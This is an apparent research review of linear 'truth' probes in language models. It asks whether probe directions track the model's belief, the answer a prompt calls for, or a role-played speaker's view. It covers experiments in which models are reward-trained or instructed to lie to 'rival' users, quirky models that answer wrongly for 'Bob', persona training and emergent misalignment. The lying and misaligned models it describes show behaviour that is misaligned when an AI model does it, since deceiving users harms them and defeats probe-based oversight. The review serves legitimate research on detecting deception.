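Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial, always labelled with the true bit, had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs.

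The second probe cannot work just by detecting the prescribed answer and whether the user is a rival. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, and no weighted sum of those two features can reverse in this way. The activations must contain something else that carries the true bit.

Whether a truth direction tracks the model's belief or the answer the prompt calls for depends on the data used to fit it. Suppose, for example, that the first entry of an activation encodes the true bit and the second encodes the answer the model is preparing to give.

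| Trial | Activation | Score, **w** = (2, 1) | Score, **w** = (1, 2) | Score, **w** = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, true bit 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Ally, true bit 0 | (−1, −1) | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Rival, true bit 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rival, true bit 0 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

All three probes classify ally trials perfectly, but the middle one gives reversed labels on rival trials because it gives more weight to the prepared answer. A mass-mean probe fitted on all four trials points along (1, 0) and ignores the prepared answer. Probes fitted only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones for the same reason. Jayabahu makes this comparison, with the user's role (ally or rival) corresponding to the statement's polarity (affirmative or negated).

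The choice of layer also matters. In Gemma, the ally-fitted probe still ranked rival trials correctly at layer 16 of 42. In one training run, its AUROC had fallen to 0.354 by layer 26 and was 0.000 from layer 29 onwards. The planned answer seems to dominate in late layers, which is a reason to look for belief in the middle layers instead. As Jayabahu notes, Mallen and colleagues found in 2024 that when a model answered untruthfully, middle-layer probes usually still gave the correct answer, while later-layer probes sometimes matched the model's output.

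It is less clear whether the reversed probe follows the prescribed answer or the answer the model actually gives, because the two are identical when a model obeys perfectly. In two other training runs, a Llama model and a Mistral model learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. On their rival trials, a probe that followed only the prescribed answer would have scored near 0, and one that followed only the actual answer would have scored near 0.5. The probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969, so in these models they mostly picked up the true bit. The same fitting procedure can therefore find different things in different models, and the ally trials don't reveal the difference.

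### Refitting a probe or freezing it

To compare several prompts or versions of a model, researchers can either fit a new probe for each or reuse one probe. Jayabahu compared these options by giving Llama-3.1-8B fifteen versions of an instruction about rivals, ranging from a hint that revealing the bit might be unwise to a strict demand to lie every time. The model's weights stayed the same, and it answered with a digit instead of a coded letter. Jayabahu fitted all the probes on ally trials.

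| Probe | Lowest AUROC for truth on rival trials | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted for each of 14 versions | 0.080 | 1.000 |
| Fitted on the fifteenth version, then frozen | 0.875 | 1.000 |

The gap was largest on one version, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly. The frozen probe could still read the truth from the same activations, but someone who had only refitted the probe might have concluded that this wording made the model suppress it.

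Differences in behaviour do not explain the spread in probe scores. Two versions of the prompt made the model lie to rivals equally often, on about 80 per cent of trials, yet their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. The wording also changed the activations, and from layer 16 onwards it changed them more on rival trials than on ally trials. A refitted probe's score reflects both these changes and changes in the probe's own weights.

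A frozen probe, however, can fail when the task changes. Jayabahu also wrote a version of the game in which the model must infer the bit from the prompt. For example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. In one reward-trained Gemma model, probes fitted on stated bits scored as low as 0.282 on these inferred bits, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. A low score from a frozen probe can therefore mean that the old direction no longer applies, and a low score from a refitted probe can mean that the new fit has found something else. Reporting both scores makes it easier to tell which has happened.

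### How much the game shows about belief

The main limitation, as Jayabahu acknowledges, is that the bit is written in the prompt, so a probe that recovers it may be reading a copy of the text rather than what the model believes. The inferred bits partly address this. In a Gemma model that had only been told to deceive, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. Other probes could already recover which quantity was larger and which way the rule ran at layers 8 and 16, so the truth probe was not simply combining these facts. The model seems to have worked out the bit in later layers. But it lied on only 55 per cent of rival trials and gave allies the right answer on only 73 per cent. No model in the study both inferred the bit and lied about it consistently.

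The two probes were also trained on unequal data. The one fitted on both kinds of trial had about 700 training examples, against roughly 350 for the ally-fitted one, and only its training set included rival trials, with correct labels. Its success shows that the true bit is still in the activations, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating truth from the prescribed answer rather than from the extra examples. An ally-only probe with 700 examples would be a fairer comparison, although more ally trials could not remove the ambiguity in the labels.

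A readable bit also need not affect what the model says. When Jayabahu added the direction fitted on both kinds of trial to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. In a model that lied on instruction, steering at layer 32 with a direction fitted the same way moved the share of truthful answers on rival trials with a true bit of 1 between 0.37 and 0.52, while the ally-fitted direction moved it between 0.16 and 0.93. The direction that tracked the truth better had less influence on the answers, perhaps because the ally-fitted direction contained more of the planned answer. However, each edit pushed every trial the same way, so it may only have made the model favour "1" or "0".

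### Instructions to answer incorrectly

The game uses an artificial fact, but researchers can create the same conflict with ordinary facts by telling a model to answer incorrectly. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under three system prompts. One described an honest assistant and asked for a correct assessment, one was neutral, and one described a dishonest assistant and asked for an incorrect assessment. The table gives the percentage of simple affirmative statements that each model labelled correctly.

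| Model | Neutral | Truthful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 97 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 98 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98 | 99 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 | 97 | 79 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 96 | 92 |

Long and colleagues describe all the models as readily following the deceptive prompt, but Mistral barely did. They analysed the activations of the two models that complied most, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, at the last token before the answer. For each prompt and layer, they fitted probes to predict the answer the prompt called for. At the best layers, TTPD probes, which correct for polarity, were 80 to 86 per cent accurate for Llama and 86 to 87 per cent for Gemma, depending on the prompt.

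They infer that the model keeps its factual signal and that later layers switch the answer, because a single boundary predicts the instructed answer under each of the three prompts. But they fitted a separate probe for each prompt, so the experiment does not support this. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other with its sign flipped. High accuracy shows that the activations separate true statements from false ones under every prompt, but not whether the two groups have swapped sides. Applying the probe from the truthful prompt, unchanged, under the deceptive one would test this. True statements would still score higher if the direction followed the truth, and lower if it followed the instructed answer.

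Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few active features out of many thousands. Average features under the truthful and neutral prompts were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. They differed much more under the deceptive prompt, and in Llama the change was greatest around layer 16. But these averages pool true and false statements. If the deceptive prompt only swapped the two groups' features, the average over equal numbers of each would not change. The measured shift could instead come from features that represent the instruction to be dishonest. Long and colleagues did not edit these features to see whether the answers changed, so their role in producing the false answers is unknown.

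Frozen directions do reverse in other experiments. For instance, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that announcing an "opposite day" reversed a direction for factual answers.

### When context should change the score

Some kinds of context, unlike an instruction to lie, give a model reason to revise its beliefs about the facts. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied how a probe's output for one sentence, the hypothesis, depends on a sentence before it, the premise. For example, the premise might be that December falls in New York's winter, and the hypothesis that New York's days are shortest in December. The prompt either affirms the premise by calling it "correct" or denies it by calling it "incorrect".

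They distinguish three things the probe might measure:

- A *prior* belief ignores the premise.
- A *conditional* belief takes whatever the prompt asserts as given.
- A *marginal* belief uses the model's own view of the premise, so it should be the same whether the prompt affirms or denies it.

Let p(h) be the probability the probe gives hypothesis h without a premise, and let p(h; q⁺) and p(h; q⁻) be the probabilities it gives h after an affirmed premise and a denied premise. The *premise effect* is PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h). Four error scores measure unwanted changes as multiples of PE.

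| Score | What it penalises | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | A premise made of random characters changes the verdict | \|p(h; random) − p(h)\| / \|PE\| |
| E2 | An unrelated premise changes the verdict | \|p(h; unrelated) − p(h)\| / \|PE\| |
| E3 | Denying the premise has the same kind of effect as affirming it | max{(p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0} |
| E4 | Denying and affirming the premise give different verdicts | \|p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)\| / \|PE\| |

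If p(h) is 0.5, p(h; q⁺) is 0.8 and p(h; q⁻) is 0.4, the premise effect is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. E3 is 0 because denying the premise lowered the probability of h, and E4 is 0.4/0.3 = 1.33. E3 should be low for a conditional belief and E4 for a marginal belief, so Schouten and colleagues do not expect both to be low.

The experiments tested Llama-2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on two datasets. EntailmentBank contains school science facts, and SNLI contains descriptions of pictures that the model cannot see. These results are for mass-mean probes on Llama-2-7B in cases where the affirmed premise implies the hypothesis. The error scores also cover premises that contradict the hypothesis.

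| Dataset and training data | p(h; q⁺) | p(h; q⁻) | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, fitted without premises | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Science, fitted with premises | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| Pictures, fitted with premises | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

On science facts, the probes behaved mostly like conditional beliefs, with low E3 and high E4. Even a probe trained without premises responded to them, and no layer had a probe that was both accurate and unaffected by premises. So a direction fitted on isolated statements does not measure only the model's beliefs before the prompt.

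Taking a premise as given is not a fault in itself. People do the same when they reason from a supposition, and the prompt does not make clear whether the premise is evidence, a supposition or a claim to assess. But the E1 and E2 scores are hard to excuse, because an unrelated premise changed the verdict by 0.57 to 0.79 times as much as a relevant one, and random characters changed it nearly as much. These scores use absolute changes, so they count random fluctuations in both directions, and they look worse where the relevant premise has little effect. They still show that the verdict can change considerably when the model has learned nothing relevant.

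The picture results show another fault. After the prompt denied that a description fitted the picture, the probe still gave hypotheses implied by that description an average probability of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for hypotheses on their own. The probe may have responded too weakly to the word "incorrect", much as some probes don't respond to "not". It could also be that denied descriptions often get part of the picture right, but that explanation is less simple.

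Schouten and colleagues then tested whether a premise's position along the direction affects the hypothesis. In Llama-2-13B, they moved affirmed premises towards "false" at layers 8 to 14 and measured the hypothesis with a probe along the same direction. The probe's probability that the hypothesis was true fell by up to about ten percentage points when the premise implied it, and rose when the premise contradicted it. If the edit had simply carried over to later tokens, both should have moved the same way, so this is good evidence that the model uses the direction when it relates one sentence to another. The test measured only the probe's output, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers changed.

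They conclude that current truth probes do not justify attributing beliefs to language models. That is reasonable for the probes they tested, but the incoherence might lie in either the probes or the models, and the models are now old. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) examined newer models, including Qwen3-4B, and found that adding context rotates what they call truth vectors, and does so more when the context contradicts what the model has learned. But each vector is the difference between the model's activations for the same statement under two prompts, one telling it to support the statement and the other to refute it. Swapping a statement's "true" and "false" labels would reverse its vectors both with and without context, so the angle between them would stay the same. The angles therefore measure how context affects the model's preparation to support or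 refute a statement, and do not depend on whether the statement is true.

Whether a shift is a fault depends on what the context contributes. The table shows how each kind of direction should respond.

| Added context | Direction for belief | Direction for the prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Credible evidence against the statement | score falls | score falls |
| Random characters or an unrelated fact | no change | no change |
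| A supposition that the statement is false, with an instruction to answer accordingly | no change | score falls |
| An instruction to give wrong answers | no change | score reverses |

The last two rows distinguish belief from the answer the prompt calls for. The first two test whether a direction responds to evidence and to nothing else. They are needed because a direction whose reading never changed would pass the last two without tracking belief.

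### Building the training set

A training set for a truth probe should include prompts that call for false answers, with true and false statements equally common under each kind of prompt. The labels must mark whether each statement is true, whatever answer the prompt calls for. Ying and colleagues did not label their expectation-inverted data this way. If the answer is a single word or letter, what that word or letter means should vary between trials.

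The tester should also check how the model answers under each prompt, separately for true and false statements. A model that always answers "True" will be wrong about half the time, which can look like lying on half the trials. The tester can separate the answer the prompt prescribes from the answer the model gives only on trials where the model disobeys, and these may be scarce. If the model obeys on 99 per cent of trials, collecting 25 disobedient ones takes about 2,500 trials.

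Comparisons between prompts or versions of a model should use one frozen probe and report scores from refitted probes alongside it. A reversed score calls for further checks, but it doesn't prove that the model's activations no longer encode the truth. If a new probe, fitted with correct labels on both honest and deceptive trials, ranks new deceptive trials correctly, the activations still encode it. This check needs known examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they have never caught lying. They can use instructed lies instead, but they would have to assume that the direction also works for lies the model tells without instruction.

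## Telling the model's belief from a simulated speaker's

Language models learn from text by many different writers, so predicting the next word often requires guessing who is speaking. A sentence that begins "The shape of the Earth is" tends to end differently in an astronomy textbook than in a flat-earther's newsletter. This motivates the speaker reading, the interpretation that a truth direction represents the views of whichever character the model is simulating.

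Two studies from 2026 had models speak as someone who disagrees with the default assistant. The truth direction reversed in one study but barely moved in the other, so the results seem to contradict each other.

### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, used the speakers in training text to explain why models can distinguish true statements from false ones. Training text comes from many sources, and none is right about everything, but reliable sources resemble one another, for instance in their formal style and in the facts they agree on. A model that groups these sources into a truthful *persona* can infer how reliable the current speaker is and continue the text accordingly.

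This differs from the speaker reading, which predicts a high score when Aristotle says that the Sun orbits the Earth. A direction that marks reliable speakers should give that sentence a low score.

The evidence came from testing Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on the misconception questions in TruthfulQA. Using only the question, a linear probe predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy suited to groups of unequal size) of about 65 per cent. This is weak support, because the probe could be detecting trick questions. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it picks up the question's style or a false assumption in it.

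They also trained Alpaca on some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | Another set of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 54 |
| True answers to TruthfulQA | 74 | 59 |
| False answers to TruthfulQA | 10 | 31 |
| Ordinary trivia | 24 | 45 |

Training the model on true answers about some subjects made it more truthful about others, as one would expect if training had switched it to a different persona. But the correct answer in TruthfulQA is often "no", and a model could learn to give that answer more often without changing persona. On the other set of misconceptions, the gain of five points is well within the margin of error of about ten, while the fall to 31 per cent is outside it. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that a model can learn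 to be generally wrong than that it can learn to be generally right.

Joshi and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on equations by invented speakers so that they could control its training data. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, so the true answer for 3 and 2 might be 5 and the false answer 1. In one version, two speakers used the true meaning at least 80 per cent of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20 per cent of the time. In the other, each speaker was reliable about different operators, so no group was reliable on all of them. Probes for whether the model's next answer would be true worked better on new operators in the first version.

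The small model also seemed to work out both the true and the false answer, then pick the one that suited the speaker. Just before it answered, one probe recovered the true result with at least 92 per cent accuracy and another recovered the false result with at least 79 per cent, whether or not the speaker was reliable. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation reached at most 48 and 25 per cent. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their setup was simpler than real text, since the equations named the speaker and the true and false answers were equally easy to compute.

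### Several believers at once

If large models also hold more than one view at a time, the speaker's view need not replace the model's own. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for two views of one situation in Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and fitted probes on the model's attention heads. Some probes predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and others predicted whether Noor would believe it.

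Many heads encoded whether a statement was true in the story. Most were no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy. These heads must encode more than "the statement is true" and "Noor saw the swap" as separate features, because missing the swap reverses Noor's verdict on both statements, and no weighted sum of the two features can produce that reversal. The model must have computed something about Noor's point of view.

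Zhu and colleagues then edited the heads while Mistral answered questions about what characters believe. Without edits, it answered 33 per cent of the false-belief questions correctly. Adding a direction for the character's belief left accuracy about the same, at 30 per cent. Adding a direction that marked a statement as believed by the character and false in the story raised accuracy to 66 per cent, which shows that the model uses these directions. Accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95 to 85 per cent with the same edit.

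They describe the truth about the story as the model's own belief. But the story states that truth outright, so the heads may only register what the text presents as fact. A stronger test would use a story that contradicts something the model learned in training.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found a different arrangement in several models with about 7 billion parameters. Their prompts were like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and the model had to complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the cup's real color. The researchers searched for small groups of directions where copying the contents from one run into another would change the answer.

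One group of directions held a colour without marking whose it was. Copying it changed answers about reality 89 to 95 per cent as effectively as it changed answers about belief. Other directions, active just before the model answered, selected whether it retrieved Anna's colour or the real one. Steele and colleagues compare the selector for the real colour to a truth direction. If facts from training work the same way, a truth probe's score could depend on whose view the context leads the model to retrieve. This is a guess, because their experiments covered only colours and materials stated in the prompt.

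### A character with systematic errors

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly if it mentioned Bob. (This Alice is unrelated to the one in the CCS experiments.) Bob's errors followed rules. On addition problems, for example, he accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so he would call "37 + 15 = 62" true. The researchers made 96 of these "quirky" models, using eight base models and twelve datasets.

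They fitted probes on Alice's prompts and applied them unchanged to Bob's. To grade a probe, they computed the share of a performance gap that it recovered:

share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted with correct labels on Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted with Bob's labels on Bob's prompts. Both probes use the final layer and are graded against the correct answers. A probe whose predictions switched to Bob's answers would score about 0, and one that predicted the correct answers as well as the ceiling probe would score 1.

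The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89 per cent of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest. Its AUROC was 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. These results come from early or middle layers, which the researchers chose without looking at Bob's prompts. Probes in the last layer can follow the model's output instead, but the correct answers were still readable there. A probe fitted to that layer with correct labels on Bob's prompts did almost as well as one fitted on Alice's (0.862 and 0.867).

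One dataset bears directly on whether a truth direction represents the simulated speaker's belief. The prompt asks whether Bob, who confuses north with east, thinks that a city is in the Northern hemisphere. A direction for the speaker's belief should have tracked what Bob believes, but the best method still recovered 92 per cent of the gap in the harder test.

The objection is that Bob is barely a character. He has no history or reasons, and his name may just have become a trigger for a different rule that later layers apply to the answer. A model playing a person with a rich and coherent outlook may process the facts differently from the start.

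### A direction that reverses during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen and colleagues (2026) tested this with longer conversations, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers in turn, and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression probe gave each answer a score φ. They then added up the differences over all the questions q:

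margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

Suppose the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the probe scores "No" at 3 and "Yes" at −2. The question contributes 3 − (−2) = 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1, the question contributes −2. A negative total means the probe now scores the wrong answers higher overall. The subtraction removes any shift that affects both answers equally.

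Lampinen and colleagues began with a prompt announcing that it was "opposite day", followed by two questions with absurd answers. The readings of a probe fitted on ordinary questions reversed, but so did Gemma's answers, whose accuracy on general facts fell from 99 to 12 per cent. The probe might have been tracking only the answer the prompt called for, so they refitted it on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, using labels that always matched the facts. The same remedy worked in the game of allies and rivals.

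The refitted direction did not reverse on opposite day, but it did in other conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In another, it talks at length about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end of each, the margin on questions about the topic had turned negative, while the margin on general facts had stayed roughly the same. The model's answers changed in much the same way. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, counting a denial of consciousness as correct.

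| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99 | 95 | 95 |
| What kind of model it is | 90 | 87 | 63 |
| Its consciousness | 86 | 36 | – |
| Chakras | 78 | – | 0 |

Lampinen and colleagues replayed both conversations from existing scripts, as though Gemma had generated the assistant's lines. The results were similar when Gemma generated its own side of the consciousness conversation. Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly changed after Gemma appeared to have written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, and it changed only somewhat after a story about a language model gaining consciousness. Unusual content in the prompt is therefore not enough to reverse the direction.

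The best evidence for the speaker reading comes from a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. A reader weighing the arguments might change their mind once or twice, but not every time the other side spoke. The researchers also extended the chakras conversation with a final exchange in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier claims. This moved the margin a good part of the way back.

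Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes come from role-play, not from a change in what the model knows. The direction could still be tracking the prescribed answer, since a model that has argued for its own consciousness for several turns is under pressure to stay consistent. A direction that withstands one explicit instruction to invert answers may still be affected by subtler demands like this. The study also used only a few conversations.

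Steering has a practical problem, because adding the same direction can have opposite effects in different contexts. In one experiment, the researchers fitted another direction just before the answer, where it predicted whether the answer would be "Yes" or "No". Adding it in an empty context pushed Gemma towards "Yes" on the chakras questions, but adding it after the chakras conversation pushed Gemma towards "No". The effect did not reverse on the consciousness questions, so testing only that long conversation would have missed the reversal. The margins were measured at a different token, so the experiment does not show that the factual direction itself controls the answers.

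### Historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues got a very different result with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. They gave the models 15 historical characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each character, they wrote 120 *era-believed* falsehoods and 120 *era-false* ones. Darwin, for example, would have accepted the era-believed claim that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light, and rejected the era-false claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. They fitted a probe on Marks and Tegmark's datasets and rescaled its scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1.

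They tried several ways of creating the characters. The simplest was a system prompt. *Persona fine-tuning* trained the model on 300 answers written in character. *Character training* taught the model to prefer the character's responses to its own, and then to describe itself as the character. For comparison, they also trained a model on bad medical advice to produce *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas.

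The researchers tested how firmly each model held a false claim by presenting the claim as the model's own statement and replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama.

| Training | Rise in score of false claims | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
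| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, falsehoods that people in the character's era believed scored 0.43, while truths the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. A direction that represented only the speaker's view should have scored the two alike. Fine-tuning raised the falsehoods' score by only 0.05, from about 0.38, which is about a tenth of the way to the truths' score.

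The models' behaviour agrees with the probe here. When challenged about the aether, the fine-tuned Darwin replied that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. This might reflect only the modesty in his character description, but models with this training defended era-true statements 65 per cent of the time, so they did not back down from everything.

System prompts also had a selective effect. At layer 30 of Llama, they lowered the scores of every kind of statement, but they lowered era-believed falsehoods less (by 0.91 on the probe's raw scale) than era-false ones (by 1.88). Sturgeon and colleagues interpret the difference as a small nudge towards the character's outlook, but part of it isn't specific to the character. When they evoked the characters with 32 biographical questions and answers instead, the corresponding difference was 0.88, and it was still 0.67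 when the facts came from other characters' lives. In Qwen, the wrong biographies had no such effect.

The larger shifts are harder to interpret. The 0.28 for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny atrocities or praise those responsible, not from the era-believed statements, and the 56 per cent comes from a wider set of topics. Those models also defended false claims about harmless subjects, so some of their firmness is general rather than specific to harmful claims. More importantly, this kind of training changes the default assistant. The belief and speaker readings both predict higher scores, so the result cannot distinguish between them.

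The estimated effect of character training depends on the layer and the probe. The 0.124 comes from layer 30, where the original probe could not separate true from false statements in chat-formatted text. At layer 56, where it could, a probe refitted on the trained model showed that character training raised the scores of era-believed falsehoods by 0.201 more than those of era-false ones. This difference was only 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original direction but the 0 and 1 points reset on the trained model. All three differences are positive, so there is probably a shift, but its size is very uncertain.

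### Why the two studies disagree

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Gemma conversations | Historical characters |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The model's consciousness, chakras | Beliefs that science or history has since overturned |
| Context | Several turns in which the model argues for the claims | A description, a biography or earlier training |
| Who makes the claim | The model, in its reply | The user, in a message |
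| Probe's training data | Chat questions, with and without opposite day | Plain statements outside any chat |
| Measure | Correct answer minus wrong answer | Shift relative to ordinary true and false statements |

The topic probably matters most. The studies agree about settled facts, because Gemma's scores for general facts stayed roughly the same even when its scores for chakras reversed. A model may have no settled view about its own consciousness, since the evidence is poor and training has taught it what to say. Even before any conversation, Gemma's answers on both disputed topics were less reliable than its answers on general facts. A few turns of one-sided argument might then give the model a view it didn't have before. The aether is different, since today's models were trained on extensive text saying that it does not exist.

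Unsettled topics are only part of the explanation. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on Qwen2.5-7B using the first turn of a conversation, then froze it. After the user spoke again, the probe's output moved with whichever answer the model kept. The questions had short factual answers, but some of the model's answers may have been guesses that it was right to reconsider. Separating out the questions it answers the same way every time would help check this.

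Besides length, the two contexts differ in whether the speaker had already argued for the claims being tested. Gemma, or a script in its name, had argued for the claims that the questions covered, while none of the historical characters had spent a conversation arguing for the aether before the probe was applied. The weak effect of the stories suggests that this earlier arguing matters more than the number of words.

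The placement of the statements complicates this test of the speaker reading. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's message, while the assistant plays Darwin. If a direction tracks the belief of whoever is speaking, it should reflect the user's beliefs about the statement, and nothing in the prompt suggests that the user is a Victorian. So the speaker reading also predicts a small shift. Sturgeon and colleagues report that the results did not change significantly when they moved the statements to the assistant's turn, which weakens this explanation of the small shift. Even then, the model had not chosen to say the words, as von Klinski and colleagues point out in a related criticism.

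The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the two results use different measures. A negative margin means that wrong answers now score higher than right ones, but it doesn't show how large that gap is compared with the gap between ordinary truths and falsehoods. The rise of 0.05 is a distance, but it doesn't compare the right and wrong answers to the same question. Applying both measures to both sets of activations would be easy and would show how much of the conflict remains.

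Model size is unlikely to explain the difference. Within the Gemma 3 family, the reversal was clear at 27 and 12 billion parameters but almost absent at 4 billion. If that trend held across families, Llama 3.3 70B should have shown the larger effect.

### Probes that resist the speaker

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing linear probes on answers that models gave in character. They used Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, the main models in the two conflicting studies, along with Gemma 4 31B. The 15 characters came from real life, fiction and history, including a flat-earther, a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation and a medieval physician. Each character got about 100 questions that it would answer wrongly, and the final dataset had 8,916 answers.

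In the simplest version, every true answer came from the default assistant and every false one from a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the system prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both true and false answers under the character's prompt. Many of the probes failed, particularly in this second version.

A probe might fail here because it tracks the character's beliefs, because it scores answers higher for obeying the prompt, or because it detects likely text. The researchers tested each explanation separately. In the belief test, a character such as Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. Because the prompt leaves open whether she will say so, the test separates her belief from the prescribed answer, which ordinary role-play cannot do. The obedience test calls for an answer in square brackets, then offers a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square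 brackets.

Every existing probe failed at least one of the three tests. Many strongly tracked obedience or likelihood, so failing the role-play test is not by itself evidence that a probe follows the speaker. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and on examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. This probe passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best overall.

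Together with the quirky models, this is good evidence that a model can play a character and still represent what its default assistant would say, at least on settled facts. Whether a fitted direction captures this depends on the training data and the layer. So the speaker reading is wrong as a general account of truth directions, though it may well describe some of them. For disputed claims in a long conversation, the Gemma results still suggest that the direction tracks something that changes with the role.

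### A decisive test

A better experiment would use one model and one frozen direction, and change one thing at a time. It could extend Nora's case by testing each combination of what she believes and what she is told to say in the prompt. The table gives the predicted score of "7 × 6 = 13" when Nora says it.

| What Nora believes | What the prompt calls for | Belief reading | Speaker reading | Prescribed answer |
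|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | low | high | high |
| 13 | 42 | low | high | low |
| 42 | 13 | low | low | high |
| 42 | 42 | low | low | low |

Most role-play experiments compare only the first and last rows, where the speaker's belief and the prescribed answer always agree. Distinguishing the two requires the middle rows, where they differ.

The tester should run this design on settled facts and on questions where the model's answers vary with the wording. The conversations preceding each one should range from a single line to many turns. Some should argue for the claim, and others of the same length should discuss something else. The unrelated conversations are necessary because Schouten and colleagues found that even irrelevant context moves a statement along these directions.

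It would also help to have a narrator who took no part in the chakras conversation make the same claims after it ends. The narrator's sentences should also score high if Gemma has come to accept the claims, but their scores should return to their level before the conversation if only the role has changed. Prompting Gemma to examine its own beliefs could serve as a second check. When Slocum and colleagues gave models such a prompt, probe scores fell further for falsehoods from the context than for falsehoods from training.

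## Editing a model along a truth direction

If an edit makes a model's answers follow its truth direction, those answers will match whatever the direction encodes. The result of even a perfect edit therefore depends on what the direction encodes.

### What a perfect edit would yield

Suppose a model playing a character has to answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The character agrees with public opinion on all but the last ten.

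| Questions | Model's belief | Public opinion | Character's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy facts | right | right | right |
| 15 facts the model has wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 15 misconceptions the model sees through | right | wrong | wrong |
| 10 questions only the character gets wrong | right | right | wrong |

After the edit, the model always gives the answer that scores higher on its truth direction. An answer is honest if it matches the model's own belief.

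| What the direction encodes | True answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100 | 85 |
| The model's belief | 85 | 100 |
| Common opinion | 85 | 70 |
| The speaker's belief | 75 | 60 |

Editing the model towards common opinion makes it get the 15 misconceptions wrong and the other 85 questions right. Only 70 of its answers are honest, because the model and the public disagree on 30 questions. If the direction encodes the prescribed answer, an edit under a role-play prompt gives the same result as if the direction encoded the speaker's belief. Under a prompt that demands wrong answers, the edit would give no true answers and 15 honest ones, on the questions where the model believes the wrong answer.

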